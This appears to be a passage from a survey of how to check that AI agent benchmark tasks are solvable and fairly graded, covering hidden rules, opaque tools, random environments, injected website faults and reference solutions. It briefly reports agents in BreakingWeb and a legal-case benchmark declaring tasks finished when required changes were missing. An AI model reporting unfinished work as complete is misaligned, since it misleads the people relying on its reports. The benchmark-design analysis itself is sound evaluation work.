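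An agent that switches on at most one input per query cannot always work out the rules. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are on, so every such query returns 0 and the agent cannot tell which two inputs the gate is connected to. Switching on every input and then turning off one at a time would reveal them.

One of the general bounds is wrong too. Yin and colleagues write that the number of queries needed is never more than the teaching dimension, which is the most examples a teacher who knows the rule could need to single it out. In the threshold task, a teacher can convey a threshold of 6 with two examples, showing that 5 falls short and 6 does not, but an agent that does not know the threshold may need three queries. In fact, the teaching dimension is never more than the number of queries needed, because a teacher could always use the agent's own queries as examples.

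Their estimate for opponents in games has a similar problem. It grows in proportion to the number of internal states in the opponent's strategy and the number of available moves. A rock-paper-scissors opponent could change its behaviour only after one particular sequence of ten moves. This strategy needs only about a dozen states, but there are 59,049 possible sequences.

Changing the query budget is a better test of whether it caused the failures. OpenAI's o3 scored 14% on hard circuits with five queries, 24% with 10, and 44% with 30 queries and a second attempt at each answer. On hard ciphers, it scored 11%, 15% and 19% under the same conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 11% to 3% between the smallest and largest budgets. A shortage of queries may therefore explain some of the failures on circuits, but few of those on ciphers.

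The models also made little use of earlier answers when choosing their next query. When Yin and colleagues withheld all the answers from three models until the models had finished asking, accuracy on circuits and ciphers barely changed. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that chooses all its queries in advance can need many more of them. In the threshold task, it needs seven instead of three.

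### Tools without useful descriptions

The hidden rules can also include how an agent's own tools behave. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a tool may be hard to understand. Its behaviour may be deterministic and easy to describe, but the documentation is missing or wrong. Or the tool may be so complex that even its creator cannot predict everything it does, as with many search engines.

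A designer can guarantee much more in the first case. One of the benchmark's three environments contains simple functions, such as one that calculates the area of a polygon, with their names disguised and their descriptions removed. The agent can choose inputs, run the function and compare the result with what it expected. It still has to rely on the function being familiar, because infinitely many functions give the same outputs for any finite set of inputs.

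In the chess environment, the agent chooses among unlabelled tools that suggest moves. In one version, the tools are three copies of a chess program set to different strengths. If the agent knew this, there would be only six possible ways to match tools to strengths. But a strong and a weak program often suggest the same move, so a single query may reveal nothing. Hallinan and colleagues show that agents can learn from such evidence. Their method, which rewrites the tools' descriptions after observing the tools in use, outperformed earlier methods by 18.6% on average across the benchmark. They do not calculate how much evidence an agent needs.

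*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives such a calculation. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. Each tool has a random name, such as "fn_3d8a", and its inputs and outputs have disguised names too. An agent attempts five tasks in a row, with 100 actions for each.

The basic version meets the conditions well. The simulator is deterministic, the agent chooses what to call, and calling a tool does not normally change the system. If the agent gives the wrong inputs, the error message lists the ones the tool expects. Nine tools need no inputs and take one call each. The other 19 take two calls each, one to learn the inputs and one to use them. The agent can therefore get a response from every tool in 9 + 2 × 19 = 47 calls, well within the budget for the first task.

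Even if the agent knew what all 28 tools did, there would be about 3 × 10^29 ways to match them to the names. Despite this, the search is short because a single informative response rules out most of the possible matches at once.

However, a response does not always show what a tool does. Toh and colleagues count messages such as "File not found" among the 47 responses, and an agent might need more calls to interpret them. The test results are better evidence that agents can identify the tools. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each completed all five tasks in all 20 runs. On average, the 15 models completed 93% of runs with ordinary tool names but only 32% with disguised ones. GPT-5.4 completed 10% of runs with disguised names, and in every one it failed, it gave up before running out of actions.

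In a harder version, seven of the names change places between tasks. They move in a single cycle, so an agent with a complete record can find a missing tool in at most six extra calls. It calls the tool's old name, sees which tool runs instead, calls that tool's old name, and continues until it finds the one it needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5 completed them all, but they took 5.6 and 7.5 times as many extra actions as this method would need on average. Neither model had tried every tool before the first change, so they lacked the complete record that the calculation assumes. A budget based on the most efficient method could therefore be too small for agents that can solve the tasks by other methods.

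### What the agent must already know

All these guarantees depend on what the agent believes is possible. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a benchmark of mouse-controlled tasks. In one task, the agent has to drag an object into a matching outline, but the object moves by an unknown multiple of the cursor's movement. If the agent moves the cursor 100 pixels and the object moves 150, the multiple is 1.5, so the agent should move the cursor 200 pixels to move the object another 300.

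Let *D* be everything the agent has observed, *z* the hidden value, *T* the environment's response to a trial action *a*, and *A\** the right action to take afterwards. The agent has to experiment when two possible values *z*₁ and *z*₂ satisfy three conditions:

- *D*(*z*₁) = *D*(*z*₂), so the agent's observations so far are the same for both values.
- *T*(*z*₁, *D*, *a*) ≠ *T*(*z*₂, *D*, *a*), so the trial action has different results.
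- *A\**(*D*, *z*₁) ≠ *A\**(*D*, *z*₂), so the agent needs to know which value is correct.

Lu and colleagues assume throughout that the agent has prior knowledge *K*, which includes "the family of possible control laws". In the dragging task, one trial is enough because the agent knows that the object always moves a fixed multiple of the cursor's distance. An agent that also considered laws in which the multiple changed with distance would need more trials, and one that never thought of a multiple might learn nothing useful from them.

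The main objection to guarantees of this kind is that the designer knows the candidate family but the agent may not, so the guarantees cover only agents that already consider the right hypotheses.

In one task from *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to count flights but leave out those in "review queue B8". It learns that Lufthansa and Thai Airways belong to the queue and that ITA Airways does not. The queue stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, so the agent should also exclude United Airlines. But the evidence fits other rules equally well, such as excluding airlines whose names contain the letters "th", which would not exclude United. The evidence points to Star Alliance only if the agent assumes that each label stands for a published group.

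Qiu and colleagues tested methods that let a model revise its own notes after receiving feedback. They first checked that GPT-6-Luna knew each group's members and could apply the rules once told the convention. Without the explanation, the best methods gained only 2 to 5 points over a model that never updated its notes. Just stating the convention raised two methods' scores by 13 to 19 points. The stronger GPT-6-Sol often worked out the groups from feedback alone. With those two methods, it solved about 60% of the test cases that required applying a rule to new members, compared with 8% for GPT-6-Luna.

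An agent could therefore guess the convention, and the two models differ partly in their ability to do so. This is a fair test if the benchmark aims to measure how well agents form hypotheses. But GPT-6-Luna's low score does not show that it cannot apply a rule, because it did much better once it knew what kind of rule to look for.

Leaving out the family is fair when a well-informed agent would consider the right rule and the available evidence favours it over the alternatives. The best evidence for this is that somebody has found the rule without being told. For each of Battleday and colleagues' games, at least one person won on their first attempt. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for a similar check on puzzles about drawing paths through a grid. The researchers design the levels so that each wrong rule on a list fails on at least one level, then have a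 model play the game without knowing the rules. They rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules, mostly because models could not learn them. The list covers only the wrong rules that the designers' software generated, and the test may reject rules that a better player could discover.

A task is missing information if the grader rejects a rule that fits everything the agent could observe. *GlobeBench* (2026) checks for this fault by asking a language model whether a competent solver could give a different but equally defensible answer. Shetty and Braga-Neto found the fault in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents experiment in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In two of the 11 public worlds, the top grade for explaining the law requires the agent to name a "fractional operator" rather than an ordinary power law. The two descriptions predict identical forces, so no permitted experiment can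 distinguish them.

In those two worlds, models that predicted the motion accurately failed the explanation grade in all 15 cases, compared with 5 of 9 cases in worlds where the agent could identify everything the grader asked for. Each case is one model's average over five runs in one world. However, 11 of the 15 failures come from a world whose grading guide also misstates how quickly the force weakens with distance, which may have caused some of them. Low explanation scores alone do not show that a law cannot be identified. In another world, the permitted experiments were enough to identify the law, yet no model's explanation score exceeded 0.56.

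Evaluators can estimate how much an unknown rule contributes to failure by running the same task with the rule supplied. Ning and colleagues score efficiency on a scale where 100 roughly matches human players. Supplying the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, but raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, only from 8.0 to 10.1. This suggests that the smaller model struggled mostly to use the rules rather than to discover them.

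A designer can also tell the agent which family of rules to consider without revealing the rule itself. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated laboratory where agents work out how the properties of a crystal affect one another. The agents know the names of the properties and whether the equations are linear or quadratic. They can change some of the properties and then have to predict the frequency of another crystal. Many agents still failed with about half of their experiments unused, and the failed runs ended with explanations that contradicted data the agents had already collected.

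## What if the environment is random or changes during the task?

A recorded solution is evidence about the next run only if the environment behaves the same way again. Suppose a recorded run of the train task finds the cheapest ticket, pays for it and saves the PDF. In a deterministic environment, the same actions will work tomorrow, so one success proves that the task can be solved. On a live booking site, the same clicks may fail because the train is sold out, the page layout has changed or the payment doesn't go through. The recording then shows only that the task could be solved on the day it was made.

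### Sources of variation

| Source | What can go wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Live websites | Pages, prices or search results change | A frozen copy, or a simulated service that the designer runs |
| Clocks | "Friday morning" means a new date each week, or a slow agent misses a deadline | A simulated clock |
| Network faults | A request times out or the server refuses it | Faults that occur at the same point in every run |
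| Random numbers | Stock levels or listings differ between runs | A fixed seed |
| Simulated users | A language model playing a customer leaves out a detail it gave last time | Scripted replies, or repeated runs |

Some of this variation is deliberate. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), a position paper from the e-commerce company Alibaba, points out that search engines shuffle their top results for diversity and recommendation systems add random items to learn what people like. Human users barely notice, but an agent may no longer find the item that the reference solution clicked on.

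Changes to live websites can also be mistaken for weaknesses of a model. If the page with the answer has disappeared, even an agent that searches well will fail. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running several agent benchmarks under the same conditions, has an offline mode that gives every agent the same saved pages. Its comparisons of online and offline runs showed that scores depend substantially on which evidence agents can reach and in what form. Freezing a website therefore stabilises the task but also changes it. A frozen copy contains only the pages that somebody saved, so an agent that takes a sensible but unexpected route may find nothing there. The designer should run the reference solution on the frozen copy, because a success on the live site doesn't show that the copy has the pages the solution needs.

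A fixed seed makes an environment deterministic even if it looks random to the agent. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses seeds to make faults exactly reproducible in 6,800 tasks on simulated databases, files, search tools and calendars. Each task has a fault plan, which might make a particular call time out or change the inputs that a tool expects.

But a task that runs the same way every time may still be impossible. Sigdel and Baral tested three simple scripted agents on 1,000 tasks, and each passed 25%. The agents passed about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed tool inputs, and none of those with authorisation errors or rate limits. The task generator checks that each task has an instruction, consistent data, well-formed success criteria and faults that refer to existing tools. The paper describes no reference solution, so the agents may have failed every authorisation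 and rate-limit task because the scripts were too simple or because no agent could get past the faults. Raising the limit from 4 tool calls to 32 didn't change the scores, but the agents made only about three calls per task, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Solvable with what probability?

When a designer cannot remove the randomness, the transition function *T* gives a probability for each possible next state. Saying that "a solution exists" is then too imprecise, because it may mean only that a lucky sequence of events leads to success once in a thousand runs. The designer has to state how often success should be possible.

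A task is solvable with probability *p* if there is a policy *π*, depending only on the history, that in every world of *W* has probability at least *p* of reaching a state in both *G* and *F* within *B* actions. The two-door task is solvable with probability 50%, and the tiger problem with probability about 97% if the budget allows enough listening.

This probability also caps an agent's expected score. If the best policy succeeds in 90% of runs, a perfect agent will average 90%. If the benchmark counts a task as passed only when the agent succeeds in all four independent attempts, the perfect agent will pass about 66% of the time.

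Small risks add up over a long task. Ding and Wang give the example of a six-step purchase. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. These figures assume that the agent never retries. If it can notice a failed step and try once more, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the purchase succeeds 94% of the time.

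A fixed list of actions is a poor reference solution for an unreliable environment. It might fail nearly half of its runs on a task that a careful agent would almost always pass. A better reference is a program that checks the result of each step and retries when necessary.

### How many times should a reference solution run?

Suppose a reference solution fails a fraction *f* of the time. The chance that it passes *k* independent runs in a row is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

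*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

If the true failure rate were any higher, an unbroken series of *k* passes would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

3/*k* is a good approximation for more than about 20 runs. A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. If the reference passes nine runs out of ten, the upper limit on its failure rate is 39%.

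A single pass in a random environment proves that success is possible, which is enough to rule out a grader that rejects everything. But it provides almost no evidence of reliability, whereas in a deterministic environment a solution that passes once will pass every time.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that agents will face the same conditions. Ten runs on the same afternoon all use the same version of a live website, so they are weak evidence that the task can still be solved after a redesign. Ten runs with the same seed amount to one run repeated ten times. If agents will get different seeds, the reference needs to be run with different seeds too.

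A low average failure rate across a benchmark also doesn't show that each task is reliable. If 500 reference solutions each pass once, the 95% upper limit on their average failure rate is 0.6%. But one of those solutions could still fail 60% of the time, since it would have a 40% chance of passing its only run.

The limit in the table is a guarantee about the reference, and the best policy is at least as reliable. If the reference fails often, the task itself may still be reliable, because another policy might do better.

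### When answers are sometimes wrong

Randomness can also affect what an agent learns. In the task with a hidden threshold from 1 to 8, three accurate answers are enough to find the threshold. If each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the same three queries succeed only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time, because a single wrong answer makes the agent discard the half of the range that contains the threshold.

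The agent can repeat each query five times and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which has a probability of

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

All three majorities are then correct 97.5% of the time, but the agent makes 15 queries instead of 3. If it stops each vote as soon as three answers agree, it needs about ten queries in total on average. It may still need all 15, so a designer who sets the query limit at the average will cut off some agents that are doing everything right.

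Repeating a query works only if the errors are independent. If a faulty cache returns the same wrong answer every time, five queries are no better than one. Ding and Wang similarly distinguish consistency from correctness, since an environment that always gives the same false answer is repeatable but useless to the agent.

### Websites that misbehave on purpose

Some designers add faults to test whether agents can cope with them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents BreakingWeb, a set of 519 task pairs on simulated versions of seven websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Booking. An agent attempts each task once on the normal website and once with an intervention, such as a slow response, a misleading message or a decoy product. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same. The grader inspects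 the website's stored data at the end, so a "Saved" message doesn't count unless the server saved something.

Every intervention has to follow five design rules:

- It is deterministic, so the same seed always produces the same intervention.
- It is detectable, so the agent can observe the changed state on the page, in the server's response or by reading a form back.
- It is recoverable, so a competent agent can work around it with a limited number of extra actions.
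- It is "primitive-pure", which means that recovery depends mainly on one of seven behaviours, such as waiting or verifying, and that the task and intervention together involve at most two.
- It is realistic, so it corresponds to a kind of failure that happens on real websites.

The second and third rules, detectability and recoverability, do the most to make a task fair. An intervention that the agent couldn't detect would test luck rather than capability, as Yin and colleagues put it, and one that it couldn't recover from would make the task impossible.

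The interventions that caused the most failures were false reports of success. For example, the server may ignore the first two requests to add an item to the cart but reply each time that it has added the item. Later requests go through, so an agent that checks the cart can notice the problem and try again. The six main agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, failed 70% of their runs with this type of intervention.

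Across all 519 pairs, interventions lowered these agents' pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The limit of 40 actions caused few of the failures, since it ended fewer than 1% of the runs.

People coped better with interventions. On a subset of 140 tasks, an intervention lowered their pass rate from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt. When each person repeated the same task after a reset, the drop was smaller, from 80.7% to 75.0%.

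### Is every intervention recoverable?

The human results support recoverability on average, but not for every task. One pass proves that a person can recover from an intervention. People passed 75.0% of the tasks on the second attempt, so 105 of the 140 tasks have this proof. They may have passed some of the other 35 on the first attempt, but Yin and colleagues do not report how many tasks people solved at least once.

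People did not attempt the remaining 379 tasks. The evidence that those can be solved comes from reviewers and from the agents' results. At least two reviewers checked each intervention against the design rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful agent, passed 231 of the 519 tasks with their interventions in place.

The small drop in the average doesn't rule out impossible tasks. On the second attempt, people passed 113 tasks without interventions and 105 with them. This result would occur if eight interventions made their tasks impossible and the other 132 were harmless. It would also occur if more tasks were made impossible but people happened to do better on others. Different people did the two versions of each task, and chance differences between them were large. For example, on the seven tasks that mainly tested patience, the second-attempt pass rate was 43 points higher with the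 interventions than without.

One person's failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. A second person repeated 35 of the task versions, and the two people's second-attempt results agreed on only 68.6% of them. If every person had a 78% chance of passing any task, the results would still agree about 66% of the time. This suggests that many failures depended on the person rather than the task, although 35 comparisons are too few to be sure.

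Two published examples raise more specific doubts. In one, the agent has to add the cheapest item in the electronics category to the cart. The target is a cable that costs $7.99, and the intervention adds three similar products at the same price. The grader accepts only the original cable, but the instruction gives no reason to prefer it, so an agent can detect the tie but can only guess which product is correct. The train task with tied fares has the same defect.

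In the other example, the agent has to sell one shareholding and buy another. The website rejects the first two orders and then falsely reports that later ones are pending. According to the case description, the stored data never changes. If that is true for every way of placing an order, the task is impossible. But the grader recorded one unexpected new order, so at least some requests seem to have reached the server.

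An intervention that made a task impossible would produce the largest possible difference between the normal run and the run with the intervention, on any task that the agent can normally solve. Yin and colleagues argue that it could not produce a difference because it would also block the normal run, but this is a mistake, since the normal run has no intervention.

How much this matters depends on how many interventions make their tasks impossible. Without interventions, the six agents passed about 56% of tasks on average. If 6% of the interventions made their tasks impossible, this would explain about 3 points of the 22.9-point drop. If 25% did, the same share as the 140 tasks that no human passed on the second attempt, it would explain about 14 points. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower estimate, since people also failed 19% of the normal tasks. Running a scripted recovery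 on each of the 519 tasks would show how many are still solvable.

### Certifying a change before any agent runs

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) ran such a script on each of their tasks. They study what happens when a fact changes after an agent has read it. In their clinic task, the agent looks up the location of a vaccination session on a booking portal. When the agent opens the booking form, the session moves to another clinic. To pass, the agent has to book the session at its new location.

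They describe a change as *ρ* = (*δ*, *τ*, *c*, *g*):

- *δ* is the change to the stored record, here the session's new location.
- *τ* is the trigger, here the first request for the booking form after the portal has shown the old location.
- *c* determines how the agent can learn about the change.
- *g* is a guard that lets the change happen only once.

The agent's requests trigger the change, so the same actions always cause the same change at the same point, and the environment stays deterministic. If the change were timed instead, a fast agent might finish booking before the session moved, while a slow one might never see the old location.

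Before any model attempts a task, Kadu and colleagues run five kinds of check:

- The right record changes at the right moment, only once, and nothing else changes with it.
- The information shown to the agent matches the stored record and reaches the agent as planned.
- A scripted reference policy completes the task.
- Deliberately flawed scripts, such as one that books the old location, fail in the expected way.
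- The grader accepts valid runs and rejects corrupted ones.

If a check cannot run, the task is not automatically counted as passing. The researchers run the reference policy on every generated task once they have set its details, because a sound template can still produce an impossible case, such as an appointment time that the agent cannot book. BreakingWeb lacks this evidence for each task.

After each run, the researchers also check that the agent received the old value before the change occurred. If it had not, they could learn nothing about the agent from a failure to update. These checks are not perfect. When an AI agent from another company produced 39 corrupted run records to test them, the system caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean. The researchers dispute some of the verdicts that the other agent expected.

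In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 clinic tasks under three conditions. In all three, the session moved, and the page with its location stayed available throughout.

| Shown before the agent confirmed the booking | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the session's record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the new location | 15 of 16 |

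The last result shows that Opus 5 could change its plan and complete the booking within 48 actions, and that the grader would accept the result. The difference between 2 and 15 passes is very unlikely to be due to chance. But showing the new location both revealed the contradiction with the old one and saved the agent the actions needed to look it up, and the experiment can't separate these effects. When the agent got only the reminder and link, it followed the link in one run out of 16.

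### Is it fair to expect a second look?

When nothing extra appeared, the agent could still have found the new location, but it had no particular reason to look. The task is solvable by the strict definition. *W* contains a world in which the session moves and one in which it stays, and the agent's observations are the same in both until it checks again. The policy "open the booking form, return to the list of sessions, then book" works in both worlds and needs only a few extra actions.

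An agent that checks the location again just before opening the form will still see the old one, because opening the form triggers the change. Without the guard, the session could move again after every check, and no policy could guarantee success. Many real systems deal with this by rejecting a booking that relies on an outdated record, so the user knows to look again.

The strongest reason to call the task unfair is that the agent doesn't know which fact will change. Besides the session location, the published example involves another patient's appointment, an email address, a calendar and the available times. The agent learns from the instruction where to find session locations, but not that they might move. Few office workers would recheck all of this before a routine booking. If an office worker would not, then a competent reader of the instruction would not seriously consider a world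 in which the location moves, and that world arguably does not belong in *W*.

But facts do change while people work, and an agent that books the wrong clinic causes a problem even if nobody warned it. It is reasonable to test whether an agent makes a quick check before an important action. Kadu and colleagues note that a failure in the silent condition doesn't show that the agent ignored a known update, and they don't count a missing recheck as a breach of instructions.

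Their second task, approving insurance claims, gives the agent more reason to check for changes. The reimbursement limit changes before approval, and the instruction refers to the policy in force at the time of approval. Without being shown the current policy before approval, Opus 5 requested it again and passed in all ten runs. The wording may have helped, but the two tasks differ in other ways too. It was also not enough for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 passed only one of ten runs without the current policy displayed before approval, and nine of ten with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero passes to five, and in all five remaining failures it ran out of actions before approving anything. An action budget that is large enough for a simple approval may therefore be too small for a model that has to revise its plan.

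Penalising agents that do not check is easier to justify in BreakingWeb, because its published instructions require agents to verify that a task is complete before they report back. An agent that trusts a false "Saved" message has therefore skipped a required step.

Kadu and colleagues report no results for people on the silent clinic task, which would show most directly what a competent worker does. Without them, the 0 of 16 result is good evidence that Opus 5 did not recheck unprompted in this setting, but it is not evidence that the model cannot book appointments. A designer could tell the agent that details may change until the booking is confirmed, without saying which ones or when. The agent would still have to decide what to check.

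## What does a known solution prove?

A formal search like BABA-Bench's needs a complete description of the task, which few benchmarks have. Most designers rely instead on a known solution. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, six had a reference solution that a program could run. People had solved tasks in some of the others, which is a different kind of evidence.

### The routine checks

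Two checks are standard:

1. Reset the environment, run the reference solution and require the grader to pass it.
2. Reset the environment, do nothing and require the grader to fail the result.

*Anchor* (2026) reports that the reference solution earned full marks and the empty run earned zero on each of its 300 tasks in the business software Odoo. The empty run is meant to catch tasks that start out solved and grading rules that accept missing work.

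| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | Some sequence of actions leads to a result that the grader accepts | Whether that result is what the instruction asks for, whether other correct results pass, and whether an agent could find any of them |
| The reference solution fails | The solution, the environment or the grader has a fault | Which of them is at fault, and whether a different solution would pass |
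| The empty run fails | The task does not start solved, and inaction does not pass | Whether incomplete or wrong work passes |
| The empty run passes | Inaction and success get the same grade | Whether the task can be solved |

Somebody still has to check the reference solution's result against the instruction, because the solution and the grader may share a mistake, as with the outdated train fares.

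Designers should repeat both checks after any change to the environment, the grader or the solution, as BABA-Bench's designers did each time they added a delay or a decoy. Neither check uses the instruction, so both would give the same results even if an author deleted half of it. After a change of wording, someone who hasn't seen the task before should read the instruction.

In *Veritas*, a study of automatically written graders, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two checks miss. For 146 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, they made "near-misses" by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. On 24 tasks the reference solution changes nothing in the database, as can happen when the right response is to refuse a request. An empty run got full marks on 23 of these. The graders of the other 122 tasks all rejected the empty run, but 33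 of them accepted at least one near-miss. Those 33 graders rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average.

The same study found a similar weakness in DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference repair still earned full marks after the researchers removed one block of its changes. A designer who wants to rule out lenient grading therefore has to test wrong answers that are nearly right, and not only doing nothing, which is the easiest wrong answer to reject.

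A failed reference run needs investigation before anyone calls the task broken. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own system, 22 failed, 10 gave no verdict and one environment did not build. They excluded all 33 tasks but attributed the failures to their own set-up rather than the benchmark. Moving a task to a different computer, like any other change, can stop its reference solution from working, and an agent tested on their system would have met the same obstacles.

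Replaying the solution also catches many faults in tasks that an AI model has written. *Screen2Bench* (2026) describes a method for turning screen recordings into computer tasks, and compares it with simply asking a coding agent to write them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the tasks, 7 of the 37 made with the method did not work, compared with 23 of the 29 made without it. In most of the broken tasks, the recorded solution could not be replayed or did not pass the task's own grader. No task failed the check that it resets properly and starts unsolved.

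A grader's acceptance of the reference solution is weak evidence that it treats other solutions fairly, especially if the same person wrote both the grader and the reference. In the pylint task discussed earlier, the developers' own repair passes, but other correct repairs can fail. MCP-Atlas has the same problem with wording. Its grader is a language model that compares answers with a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues found that the grader accepted answers that repeated the reference facts word for word on 475 of 500 tasks, but rejected a correct paraphrase on 47.

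*DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark where agents install the software behind research papers, reduces this risk by testing each of its 51 graders on an independently built installation on a fresh machine. All 51 installations passed. An independent solution is more informative than the task author's own because nobody shaped the tests around it, but one solution per task still covers only one of the many ways to complete it.

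### When the solution knows too much

The main weakness of reference solutions is that they may use information the agent cannot get, because the task's author knows the answer before writing the solution.

Drawing on experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) describes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* how to tell a proper reference solution from a flawed one. A proper solution "will actually ask questions of the system" by running commands that reveal the problem before fixing it, while a flawed one goes straight to the fix.

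Suppose the instruction is "The delivery charge on orders since 1 March is wrong. Correct it." A flawed reference solution has a single step: set the charge on all those orders to £4.50. A proper one works it out:

1. Open several of the orders, which all have a charge of £3.90.
2. Search the shared folder for the price list that applies from 1 March.
3. Read the delivery charge in that list, which is £4.50.
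4. Write the charge from the list into every order since 1 March.

Both versions leave the database in the same state, so both pass. If the author forgot to put the price list in the folder, the first version would still pass, although no agent could know the right charge. The second would stop at step 2 and reveal the mistake. The two-door task has the same problem.

A reference solution that skips the investigation doesn't prove that a task is unfair, since the price list may well be in the folder. A few exploratory commands don't prove that the task is fair either, because a script could open the price list and then write £4.50 whatever the list contains. A designer can test for this by changing the price in the list to £4.80, updating the grader to match and running the same script again. A script that uses the list will pass both times.

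A solution that does investigate can also rely on hidden knowledge. Bercovich describes a task on invoices with misspelled entries. The reference solution matches entries by their Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. The task's author also invented the misspellings and could just as easily have chosen ones that this method misses, so the method may be less fair and general than it looks. If the solution allows two changed letters and every planted error has one or two, an agent that sensibly allows only one will fail because it did not know how bad the errors would be.

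### Solutions that go out of date

A solution can also stop working after the benchmark is published. In OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, some graders looked for particular elements on live web pages. When the websites changed, correct work no longer passed.

According to Zhu and colleagues, human experts had verified that each OSWorld task could be solved, but the benchmark had no program that could solve all the tasks automatically. Its designers therefore couldn't run such a program every week to find out which tasks had stopped working. If they had, they could have used the date of the first failed run to estimate when a website changed.

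XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, but outside organisations then sent them about 300 reports of faults. About ten people spent roughly two months reviewing and fixing these. One task asked for a file that speedtest.net no longer offered. Others asked for bookings on dates that had become unavailable, so the team extended the booking period from four months to eight or more. They also marked tasks that were likely to break again.

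Some faults did not come from changes on the web. One instruction asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The agent could reasonably double-space the empty line or leave it alone, but the original grader accepted only one choice. Replaying the reference solution could not have found this fault, because that solution made the choice the grader expected. People found it by looking at correct work that the grader had rejected. XLANG Lab mostly repaired the graders and left the instructions unchanged, to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

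### Giving agents the route

If an agent fails a task that has a working solution, a natural next step is to give it the solution and see whether it still fails. Vasudevan and colleagues did this with two models on all 47 BABA-Bench worlds, three times each. They added the verified solution to the agent's first prompt, including the operations, the evidence each one needs and any necessary waits. The tools, the 150-action limit and the grader stayed the same.

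| Model | Passed without the route | Passed with the route | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8% | 91.5% | 88% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.0% | 97.2% | 95% |

Muse Spark 1.2 passed all 47 worlds in one of its three rounds with the route. The routes therefore work under the conditions of the real test, which include a language model that translates agents' requests. The certification did not involve that model. The 47 worlds include nine that none of the 14 models had passed in the main evaluation, so those nine are difficult but not broken.

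Most of the two models' failures came from not finding the route, as Vasudevan and colleagues conclude. But besides giving the agent a plan, the route also shows which permissions it needs and how much work the case involves. In an ordinary run, the agent sees neither the permission rules nor the list of required outcomes, and agents often went wrong on these points. Of the 1,053 runs in the main evaluation that did not achieve every outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished too early. In seven of the nine worlds that nobody passed, agents achieved every outcome in 52 runs but broke a rule each time, usually by missing the same permission. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty of planning from the difficulty of knowing what the grader requires.

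A known solution also doesn't show that an agent could find the route within 150 actions, because an agent that already has the route doesn't use any actions on unhelpful offices or questions that lead nowhere. Only runs without help can show whether the limit is high enough. At least one model passed 38 of the 47 worlds that way, so 150 actions can be enough in those. The limit is probably also sufficient in the seven worlds where agents got everything except a permission, since asking for one takes few actions. No unaided run achieved all the outcomes in the remaining two, including the case of the broken walker, so nobody has shown that an agent could find those routes in time.

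The gap between following a known solution and finding one can be much larger when each attempt is slow. One of Bercovich's tasks was to install Windows XP on a simulated computer within two hours. The installation takes 30 to 60 minutes and has to run without anyone clicking on the screen. If the agent leaves one setting out of the configuration file, the installer stops to wait for input and the attempt fails. Bercovich's solution has every setting right, so it needs only one installation. An agent that has to discover a missing setting by trial has time for four installations at most, and possibly only two.

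### People as evidence

When a person solves a task without having seen the answer, this is evidence that the task gave at least one person enough information to solve it. A reference solution is weakest as evidence on this point. Vasudevan and colleagues have no such evidence for their simulated worlds, although each is based on a real case that a human advocate handled.

The ARC Prize Foundation required that people be able to beat every puzzle game in its benchmark, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them independently completed every level on first sight. If fewer did, the Foundation returned the game to its developer, who could watch recordings of where people got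 stuck. The Foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games and included 135 in the benchmark.

The required success rate was therefore 20%. The Foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them. Six or more people solved many of the games, but the rule would admit a game that eight out of ten people failed.

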